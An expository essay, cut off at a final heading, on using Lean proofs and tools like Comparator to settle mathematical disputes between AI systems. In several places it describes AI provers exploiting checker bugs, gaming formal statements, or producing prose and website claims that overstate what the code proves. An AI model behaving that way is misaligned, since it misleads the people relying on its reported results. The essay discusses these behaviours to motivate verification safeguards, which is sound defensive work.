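# Using proof assistants to settle disagreements between AI systems about mathematics

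## What it means for a proof assistant to decide between two answers

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof that a person or AI system has written in a formal language. Mathematicians have mostly used proof assistants to confirm results they already believed, such as the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. When two AI systems give conflicting answers to a mathematical question, someone can also write the question in the formal language, look for a proof of either answer, and have the proof assistant check any proof they find. A proof that passes settles the question in favour of the answer it supports, whichever system produced it.

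Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

### A small disagreement, worked through

Suppose a user asks two models whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. Model A answers yes and model B answers no. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53, so anyone who extrapolated from the first few dozen cases would side with A.

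In Lean the two claims look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem claimA : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := sorry

theorem claimB : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := sorry
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ¬ means "not", and `Nat.Prime` is a library definition of a prime number. The formal statement is the part between the name and `:=`. It is the claim written in Lean's language, separate from any proof of it. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. In Lean, 0 is a natural number. This makes no difference here because 41 is prime, but in other disputes such a small convention can make the formal statement a different question from the one people were arguing about.

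The trouble for A comes at n = 40. Since 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, adding another 41 gives 41 × 41, or 1681, which is not prime. So B's side has a short proof:

```lean
theorem claimB : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 : Nat.Prime (40 ^ 2 + 40 + 41) := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The line `intro h` assumes, for the sake of contradiction, that A is right, and names that assumption h. The next line applies h to 40 to get the claim that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. Then `norm_num`, an arithmetic routine, proves this claim false, which completes the contradiction. A's claim therefore cannot be proved in Lean unless Lean's logic is inconsistent.

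Routines like `norm_num` are called tactics. They can be long, complicated programs and can have bugs, but a tactic only produces a proof term, a fully spelled-out version of the proof, which a small core program called the kernel then accepts or rejects. Technically, a statement in Lean is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and the kernel checks that the object has the type the statement requires. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. This makes the arrangement attractive for a dispute between AI systems, because the check is the same whether B found the number 40 by insight, brute force or luck.

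Every proof also starts from unproved assumptions. Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together. The command `#print axioms claimB` lists the axioms that a proof depends on, and the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs explains how to read the list. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it relies on is incomplete. An unfamiliar name means that somebody has added an assumption, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that assumption is true.

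The definition of a prime number in the example comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where human reviewers vet the definitions and theorems. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. In a dispute, both models have to use Mathlib's definition of "prime" instead of supplying their own.

Mathlib can also contain a statement long before anyone has proved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes work on Mathlib that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day, reports that volunteers isolated Mathlib's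 statement in its own file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines to find out what they proved. Running proof checkers over the exported proof was a separate task, as was vetting the statement itself, which experts in Lean and number theory had already done.

A person can write two lines of Lean about n² + n + 41 in a minute, but formalizing research mathematics can take far longer. By Hales's count, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years. AI systems now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalization. Hales's examples from 2026 include Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Without autoformalization, it would make little sense to use Lean to settle everyday disagreements between AI systems,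 and the effort a formal proof requires still varies enormously from one question to the next.

### How the search for a proof can end

Once both statements exist, the search can prove A's side, B's side, both, or neither.

A proof of one side settles the dispute over the formal statement, because the two claims are exact opposites and at most one can be true. If the kernel rejects A's proof, the dispute stays open, because that proof is defective but A's claim may still have a valid one. A failure can settle the dispute when a program can answer the question by calculation. Lean's `decide` tactic does this by computing whether the statement is true. It proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5, but on 1 ≠ 1 it fails with an error message that the proposition is false.

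If neither side finds a proof, the most likely reason is often that nobody searched hard enough or the provers were too weak. But some questions cannot be settled from the axioms. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Lean uses type theory instead of set theory, but Hales explains that mathematicians can translate between the two if they add some very large infinities to the set theory. Those additions do not settle the continuum hypothesis, so Lean could never decide between two models that disagreed about it.

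The question about n² + n + 41 belongs to an easier class, because a computer can test the claim for each particular n. If a claim of this kind is false, some number fails the test, and checking that number proves the claim false. If the claim is true, a proof may not exist in the system being used, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any fixed, consistent set of axioms that a computer can list will fail to prove some true claims of this form. So a long time without a proof of either side is weak evidence about which side is right, and it is hard to say how weak without knowing how thoroughly anyone looked.

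Proofs of both sides would be alarming, and Lean offers a one-line test of how alarming. A proof of "not P" in Lean is a function that turns any proof of P into a contradiction, so one can simply feed it A's proof:

```lean
theorem disaster : False := claimB claimA
```

If Lean accepts this line, the two statements are opposites, and either an axiom or the checker is faulty. Every statement follows from `False`, so no verdict from that setup could be trusted. Such failures are rare, but the Lean release notes of 28 July 2026 record a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove `False`.

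If Lean rejects the line, the statements are the first thing to check. Model A may have translated its own answer as `∀ n < 40, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)`, which is true. B's statement is also true, so the two don't conflict.

### When the answers are numbers

Many disagreements between models are about a value. For example, two models might answer 12 and 14 when asked how many primes are below 40. The first answer can be written formally as `((Finset.range 40).filter Nat.Prime).card = 12`. A proof of this statement refutes 14 and every other answer, because the count has only one value.

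Disproving one number does not prove the other. Unlike claims A and B, "the count is 12" and "the count is 14" can both be false. If the question were about primes below 42, both models would be wrong, because the count is 13. A proof that the count is not 14 would then rule out one model's answer without confirming the other's. Settling the question therefore requires a proof of the value itself.

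The statement can also leave out both proposed answers. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, show a challenge file with a blank for a number and a theorem giving the condition that number must satisfy. In the example, the number has to exceed 37, and a solver fills in 38 along with a proof. A counting question fits the same form, but someone has to require a plain numeral. Otherwise, a solver could fill the blank with the expression "the number of primes below 40" and correctly prove that it equals itself, which wouldn't answer the question.

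### Disagreement as a signal for expert time

Experts are scarce, and disagreements between models are an easy way to help identify which problems they should check. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and detecting the conflict doesn't require an answer key.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports experiments that used a second model's probabilities to judge a first model's answer, and then to choose which questions to send to a stronger model. On GSM8K, which contains school-level arithmetic word problems, this recovered on average about 63 percent of the performance gap between the weaker and the stronger model, with no labelled data. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it recovered about 80 percent. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) similarly uses a probe to predict disagreement and hand the work to a stronger model. In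 both cases the stronger model's answer is final, which helps only if that model is more reliable on the question at hand.

Other projects send the hard cases to people. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, following a written set of rules, and scored each remark by how far the models split. With p_c for the share of the n models that chose label c, the score is

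D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

which is 0 when all models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. A split of five against one comes to about 0.25, and three against three to about 0.39. The five-to-one score is the same whether the five are right or the one is. He and colleagues make the same point about their measure, which picks out contested labels and does not identify mistaken ones.

Someone has to settle the disagreements, and in their study experts did. They labelled contested remarks and explained their reasoning, and a model rewrote the rules accordingly. Labelling accuracy reached 64.9 percent under the new rules, against 57.8 percent under rules that experts had refined by hand over six months. Two automatic methods that revised the rules without expert labels did worse than the original rules. This was a single annotation project, far from mathematics, but I expect that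 in mathematics too, finding contested cases is useful only if something reliable then decides them. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a comparable procedure for public comments, in which models see one another's labels and can revise their own, and human effort goes to the comments on which they still disagree.

Settling a disputed mathematical answer can take an expert weeks of reading. With a formal proof, the proof assistant checks the steps, and people only have to read the statement, which takes less time. This method doesn't catch cases where both models give the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

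### Simpson, Kapranov and Voevodsky

Human mathematicians have had a long dispute with no arbiter. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper in which they claimed to prove that strict ∞-groupoids capture everything in homotopy types. Homotopy types are shapes considered up to continuous deformation. Strict ∞-groupoids are algebraic structures that record points, paths between points, paths between those paths, and so on, with laws of composition that hold exactly.

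In October 1998 Carlos Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that the equivalence claimed in the Kapranov–Voevodsky paper could not be right, because no strict structure of this kind can represent even the ordinary two-dimensional sphere. His argument concerns the composition of two-dimensional paths that start and end at the same constant path. The laws of a strict structure make the order of composition exactly irrelevant, but for the sphere the order is irrelevant only up to a further deformation, which carries information that the strict structure loses. Simpson concluded that if two propositions in the paper were true, then the later corollary stating the equivalence was false, but he did not identify the step at which the proof went wrong.

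Earlier negative results had not directly contradicted the 1991 theorem. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had used a narrower definition of groupoid, and Clemens Berger's result covered only the standard way of turning groupoids into shapes. Simpson wrote the new argument to cover any reasonable way of doing so, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky had used. The literature then contained a proof of the theorem and a proof that it was false. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, Simpson concluded that one of the two papers had to contain an error.

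Voevodsky told the story in the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter in 2014. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and decided that their construction avoided it. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper. He gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not identify the faulty step, so it was unclear which paper was wrong. Second, mathematicians rely on reputation, and both he and Kapranov had established theirs by then. Other researchers quietly stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged the two men. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the general problem that no researcher can verify every result new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

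Finding the error took longer still. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) noted that most people in the field seemed to accept Simpson's side, but that it was still unclear where the mistake was. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample to that sentence.

A formal proof of Simpson's result could have shortened the dispute. The kernel would have checked that the theorem followed from its definitions, so nobody would have needed to find the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof first, and reputations would not have mattered. Some of the argument would probably have moved to the definitions, because Kapranov and Voevodsky already believed that this type of objection did not apply to their construction. But it is much easier to settle whether a page of definitions is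 the intended one than which of two long papers contains a mistake.

In 1998 using a proof assistant was not an option. Voevodsky began looking for a practical one around 2000, after finding a mistake in another of his papers, which several groups had studied since 1993 without noticing the error. He found none suited to the mathematics he was doing, and later helped build the foundations for one. He named Tom Hales and Carlos Simpson among the very few mathematicians who were trying to advance computer verification in those years.

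## Four views on how far a formal check settles a dispute

If Simpson had published a formal proof in 1998, part of his disagreement with Kapranov and Voevodsky would probably have become a disagreement about definitions. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a shift achieves. This became a practical question on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers with claims of new results across mathematics, many of them accompanied by Lean code. Nobody could referee that many papers quickly, so mathematicians had to decide how much the code alone established.

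Some hold that a formally checked proof ends a dispute. Others say that it only moves the dispute to the formal statement, that it doesn't assess the written argument, or that it takes too much effort to try first. Some mathematicians hold more than one of these views, partly because two AI systems can disagree about an answer, about what the question means, or about why an answer is right.

### A checked proof ends the dispute

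Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The referees could not settle whether it was right, and eventually reported that they were 99 percent certain of it. Hales then turned to formal proof, and he and his collaborators produced one about 500,000 lines long. He values mathematics for its consistency and for a reliability that science and civilization can depend on.

The idea of a mechanically checkable proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a finite list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no taste or expertise, so two people who accept the same axioms can't reasonably disagree about whether it is a proof. Lean's kernel does the equivalent check for a richer logic.

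The kernel's size matters because people can read a small program, and anyone who distrusts it can write another. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes four additional kernels that come with Lean and a single command that runs a proof through all of them. So the losing side of a dispute can repeat the check on its own machine instead of taking the winner's word for the result.

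A kernel is also impartial, whereas human referees have friends, rivals and careers, and an AI grader may have learned from much the same text as the systems it grades. According to the Simons Foundation, mathematicians can confidently build on a formalized result wherever it was published. Voevodsky gave reputation as one of two reasons the error in the ∞-groupoids dispute lasted so long. With a checked proof, a student would have had the same standing as Voevodsky.

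This argument is even stronger for AI systems, because they can produce a fluent wrong proof as easily as a right one. In his slides, de Moura cites Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who resolved a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős. ChatGPT wrote the Lean proof and Lean verified it. Without the verifier, de Moura comments, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. Emily Riehl makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. In 1913 G. H. Hardy had to decipher the letter in which the unknown Srinivasa Ramanujan set out his ideas, but if a claim arrives with a Lean proof, a mathematician only needs to understand the technical terms in the theorem's statement.

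The research group Epoch AI uses this rule in a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from Erdős's problems. A model resolves a conjecture by submitting a proof of it or of its negation. One of the problems asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A proof of any one of them would refute the other two, without anyone having to grade a written argument.

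People who hold this view don't have to believe that the checker is perfect. De Moura grants that a compiler bug could still let a false proof through, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. But the alternative to a kernel is a human referee or another AI system, and both make mistakes more often. The two sides can also agree on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, which answers the usual complaint that Lean checks only that statement. For example, Mathlib already had its statement of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, and Alpöge released the proof in November 2026. After such an agreement, a side that rejects the verdict has to say which axiom it rejects or where the checker went wrong.

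### A checked proof moves the dispute to the statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has argued for years that mathematicians should use proof assistants. He is more guarded about the phrase "checked in Lean". He wrote Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) in answer to two reactions to OpenAI's release. Some people said that papers with Lean code must be correct. Others said that Lean had had a kernel bug and that AI systems cheat, so the code was worth little. Buzzard thinks the code carries an important signal, but only after someone has answered four questions about it:

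1. Is the formal statement the same claim as the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem it states?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's official kernel?

His example for the first question is a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version is `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

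Buzzard notes that the mistake would stop anyone from proving the statement. That protects a reader assessing a single claim, but not in a dispute, where a proof of the negation also counts. If one model asserted Fermat's Last Theorem and another denied it, the second could prove the negation of the flawed statement in a couple of lines. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, so the model that was wrong about the theorem would win.

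A Lean expert would spot the missing condition at once. Other statements are much harder to read, because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list were correct.

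He adds that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning is sound for some errors. A random slip in the definition of one group would probably make the classification false, and then no proof would exist. But a slip that weakened the theorem would make it easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence against errors of that kind. The Fermat example also shows that a statement made false by a slip can still produce a verdict when both sides are searching.

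Code can also prove a true and interesting theorem that isn't the disputed one. In one of its papers, OpenAI claims to prove in full Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. But the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the proof of that corollary an impressive achievement in itself and points out that OpenAI never said the code proved the full conjecture.

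The second question can be hard to answer, because compiling a large project takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, and his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't comment on the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

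Code that compiles may still fail the third question, because Lean only prints a warning about `sorry` and accepts added axioms. Custom notation can also make a line look like the disputed claim but mean something else. The fourth question covers a proof that passes all these tests because it exploits a fault in the kernel. The natural precaution is to check the proof with several independently written kernels.

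The four questions can have different answers for the same code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four to 26 Lean files on a website written by instances of an AI model. Six kernels accepted every file. But under the latest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on a standard axiom that the site had said they avoided. Thirteen sentences on the site also overstated what the files proved. The compilation failures came from changes in Lean, and the extra axiom didn't change what the theorems meant. Only the thirteen sentences could have misled someone about which mathematical claim was true, and the kernels could not detect them.

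Terence Tao has described how hard it can be to identify the intended claim. In January 2026 he reported that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt. He qualified this by saying that AI had solved it "in the spirit of the problem", which the community around the Erdős problems website had reconstructed. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant. If two models read such a problem differently, both can have valid Lean proofs, and the proofs won't settle which reading Erdős intended.

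Mathematicians who work on these problems already take more care over the statement than the proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes Tao's account of problem 367, for which Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle to complete the Lean formalization but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". Epoch AI took most of the statements for its benchmark from an existing public library and used an AI pipeline to translate another 17 problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed each new translation.

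The formal proof is still useful on this view, because a few definitions are easier to agree on than a long argument. But the view implies that someone other than the side with the proof should also read the statement.

### A checked theorem leaves the written argument unjudged

If two models agree on a theorem but one says that the other's proof is wrong, a formal proof of the theorem may do nothing to settle the dispute. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain why by separating two tasks that people call autoformalization. The first is to take a written proof and produce any Lean proof of the same theorem that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second is to translate the written proof itself, so that each definition, lemma and step in Lean means the same as its counterpart in the text. An AI system can succeed at the first task by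 discarding the written argument and finding a better one.

Their simplest example concerns the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorizes it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct version is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT and asked for the same argument in Lean. The reply contained a proof with the correct factorization, and it compiled.

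A model that had objected to the original proof would have been right, but anyone who looked only at the result of the Lean check would have thought the objection had failed.

In a second example the written proof is correct. The theorem says that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the trace of A², which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is at least 0. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, where the trace becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof skipped the change of basis and used the symmetry of A directly:

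tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

Both arguments work, but the Lean proof doesn't test the written one. Bastounis and colleagues also describe cases where the prose claims more than the code proves, and they argue that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations contains examples.

On one view, the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but the prose still needs the same peer review as any other paper because its lemmas and intermediate results may be wrong. Such errors matter to someone who wants to use a lemma or to a student learning the method, but less to a user who only needs to know which of two models' conflicting answers is right.

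Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theoretical result about the second task: resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs, and they prove that even an algorithm with a perfect halting-problem solver could not translate every text faithfully. The result rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to compare with its code. They used ChatGPT to help find discrepancies in a long, technical one.

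Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects for a different reason in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. It troubled him that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to examine the solutions.

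Friedman's argument rests on what he thinks proofs are for. René Descartes proposed to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it, and Friedman thinks mathematicians are unusual in being able to work to that standard. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, in which people soon convince themselves that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points by trying to picture a counterexample. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who believes only what they are compelled to. Lean automates the skeptic's part. Friedman thinks the resulting certificate is a poor substitute for a person's own doubts, because mathematicians sharpen their intuitions by doubting.

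Readers of Proofs and Prompts who side with Hales could reply that a kernel is an odd sort of authority, since anyone can rerun, inspect or replace it, which nobody can do with a famous professor. This reply doesn't refute Friedman's point, which is about a person's own knowledge. But a user choosing between two answers needs a justified belief about which is right, and Friedman himself thinks that Lean provides one.

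Other mathematicians emphasize understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers can be useful but are not the main value of academic mathematics. He doesn't think outsiders could order the answers they need and skip the explanations, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. That argument also applies to choosing a formal statement, since someone who doesn't understand a subject may use Lean to settle a question that misses the point of the disagreement.

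Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, starts from a sentiment he hears throughout the mathematical community, that proofs used to be a good proxy for human understanding but no longer are when a machine can generate them without any human understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, comparable to the credit mathematicians have received for solving open problems. Buzzard shares some of this concern. *ai for mathematicians* (2025) quotes him as wanting proofs that are correct and that also explain to humans why they work. He worried about whether language models' proofs would be correct and whether theorem provers' proofs would explain enough.

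### Most disagreements call for something cheaper

Few people defend this whole position, but several parts of it have supporters. One part came up before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require written proofs. AI developers could enter with prose or Lean code. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Joseph Myers argued that a proper comparison between the prose entries and human contestants' work needs the same mark schemes, which the organizers don't publish. He concluded that developers who wanted an independent assessment should have asked the organizers to let the contest's own markers grade the AI scripts after the human ones.

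Myers was concerned with fair scoring, not with the cost of Lean, but his proposal still shows that a kernel can't give partial credit. Olympiad markers give each solution up to seven points, so a nearly complete argument earns more than a hopeless one, whereas a kernel rejects both. A proof assistant can't settle a disagreement between two models about whether a student's solution deserves five points or six, because there is no theorem to prove.

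He also noted that some geometry problems were awkward to state in Lean because Mathlib lacked definitions, though it had more of them than a year earlier. A human marker can read such a problem as it stands. Probably the best argument for juries and for AI graders that read prose is that they work on the original question, so there is no translation to get wrong. An expert can also report that a question is ambiguous and that both models' answers have merit. But a grader has to judge a written argument step by step, and Hales turned to proof assistants because that is hard to do reliably.

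Simple computation takes less effort than either. A short program can settle whether n² + n + 41 is always prime by testing values up to n = 40, where the result is not prime, and another can count the primes below 40. A formal proof adds protection against a bug in the program, but running a second, independently written program removes much of the same risk. Computation has a narrow range because no finite number of successful tests can prove a claim about all natural numbers.

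One view is that formal proof takes too much work to use on every dispute. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the ordinary proof's length the de Bruijn factor, and a large factor used to mean months or years of human work. On this view, it makes sense to try computation first, then graders or a small jury, and to use formal proof only for the few disputes that are both important and still unresolved.

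Mitchell Taylor's experience suggests that formal verification is getting easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that advances in AI now let mathematicians verify their own papers, and he gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a frontier model. Buzzard, who introduces the post, doubts that he would have believed this in 2024. Hales quotes Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, who predicted in January 2026 that autoformalization might become easy and ubiquitous within the year, whichever proof assistant people used.

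Easy formalization may create new problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. People have underestimated this type of work before, in computing. Nesterov recalls that John von Neumann expected low-skilled workers to turn informal instructions into machine code, because the job looked purely mechanical. The software industry ended up needing large numbers of highly skilled people. AI systems may now do most of the translating, but for disputed questions someone still has to read the formal statement.

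### Where the views make different predictions

Part of this argument is about values. No experiment will show whether a person who trusts a kernel really knows a theorem, or how much credit an explanation deserves. But the views also depend on measurable facts.

Hales and de Moura's position that a checked proof ends a dispute depends on kernels very rarely accepting false proofs, even when AI systems are looking for bugs, and on independent kernels rejecting most of the false proofs that one kernel accepts. Running several kernels would add little if they shared the same faults.

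If Buzzard is right, most wrong verdicts will come from mistranslated statements and very few from kernel bugs. The mistranslations should be concentrated in areas where Mathlib lacks definitions and in problems whose original wording was loose. Someone with more confidence in formal checks would expect mistranslations to be uncommon once both sides use Mathlib's definitions and agree on the statement in advance. Deciding between these views would require knowing how often AI translators get a statement wrong and how often reviewers notice.

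If Bastounis and colleagues are right, some papers with valid Lean proofs will contain real mistakes in the prose. The seriousness of these mistakes matters as much as their number. An author can correct a wrong exponent in a minute, but a proof whose central idea fails has no value as an explanation, even if the theorem is true. Supporters of formal checking would expect most of the mistakes to be minor. Friedman's objection doesn't depend on the number of mistakes, since he would want to study the proofs even if all were correct.

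To make their case, supporters of methods that take less work than formal proof need to compare the two on the same set of questions. They predict that computation, graders and juries will nearly always choose the same answer as a formal proof on routine problems, and that the search for a formal proof will often find nothing on the others. Advocates of formal checking expect graders to do much worse on hard problems, where a wrong proof can be long and persuasive. They also expect coverage, the share of disagreements in which the search reaches any verdict, to rise as AI provers improve and formalization takes less work.

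## Whether the checker's verdict can be trusted

Suppose model B, in the dispute over n² + n + 41, sends 50,000 lines of Lean instead of a short proof, with a note that Lean accepted them. Nobody will read the code. The note settles the dispute only if five conditions hold, any of which can fail while the others hold: all of the code compiles, no step is a placeholder, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the kernel works correctly, and the theorem is the statement the two sides agreed on.

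How much checking is worthwhile depends on where the proof came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is reasonable in a dispute, because one side is trying to prove something false. If the formal statement correctly expresses the disputed claim, that side can succeed only by misleading the user or exploiting a bug.

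### What each check excludes

Compiling the code is the weakest test. If a theorem compiles without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted its proof, which rules out unfinished steps in that proof and errors caused by accidental bugs in tactics. Lean's editor shows the same result as two blue check marks beside the theorem. But the marks also appear when the theorem depends on an earlier lemma whose whole proof is `sorry`, so B's main theorem could look finished despite a gap thousands of lines above it.

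The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes placeholders, invented assumptions and any reliance on compiled code. Some tactics can settle a large calculation by running it as an ordinary program, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. The verdict then depends on Lean's compiler, and external checkers cannot repeat the calculation. Since version 4.29, Lean has listed a separate axiom for each such calculation. If the two sides allow only the three standard axioms, they exclude these calculations along with placeholders and invented assumptions.

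Neither test is enough against malicious code, because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and these can interfere with the check. The tool lean4checker reads the compiled files afterwards and sends every declaration through the kernel again, which catches theorems added without a kernel check. Its result is reliable only if the compiled files are well formed and nothing has compromised the computer.

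Two faults from the summer of 2026 show why it helps to keep the checker separate from the code it checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to prove `False`, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's runtime, outside the kernel, that allowed check marks to appear beside a bogus proof in the editor.

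### Comparator

None of these checks compares B's theorem with the statement the two sides agreed on. Lean's developers wrote Comparator to make that comparison. It was originally meant to support the AIMO competitions, where AI systems submit proofs and have a strong incentive to find shortcuts. The developers recommend always using it when a proof may be malicious.

Comparator works from two files. The challenge file contains the agreed statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and somebody trustworthy writes it. The solution file repeats the statement with a real proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the program builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then compares the two exports, checks the axioms and sends the solution through the kernel. If the solution passes, Comparator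 guarantees that each listed theorem

1. proves the same statement as the challenge file,
2. uses only the permitted axioms, and
3. has a proof that the Lean kernel accepts.

The comparison covers every definition that the statement uses. If B's code had changed the meaning of "prime", the two theorems would still look the same, but Comparator would reject the solution.

The guarantees assume that the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy. They also assume that the user has not already compiled the solution on that computer, because its code could have altered the challenge. The sandbox has to work, the supporting programs have to be in place, and the account running Comparator must not have special privileges. Finally, the kernel has to be correct. If the user also runs nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming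 language Rust, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

In a dispute, each side needs its own challenge file, because a solution must prove every theorem listed and no sound proof could establish both A's claim and B's. Writing out the two opposite statements also avoids a problem with using one file that has a blank for "true" or "false". A solver could fill the blank by restating the question, as in the prime-counting example, so Lean's developers want a further check, possibly by a person, on every fill-in-the-blank answer.

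### Bug 14576 and the Collatz conjecture

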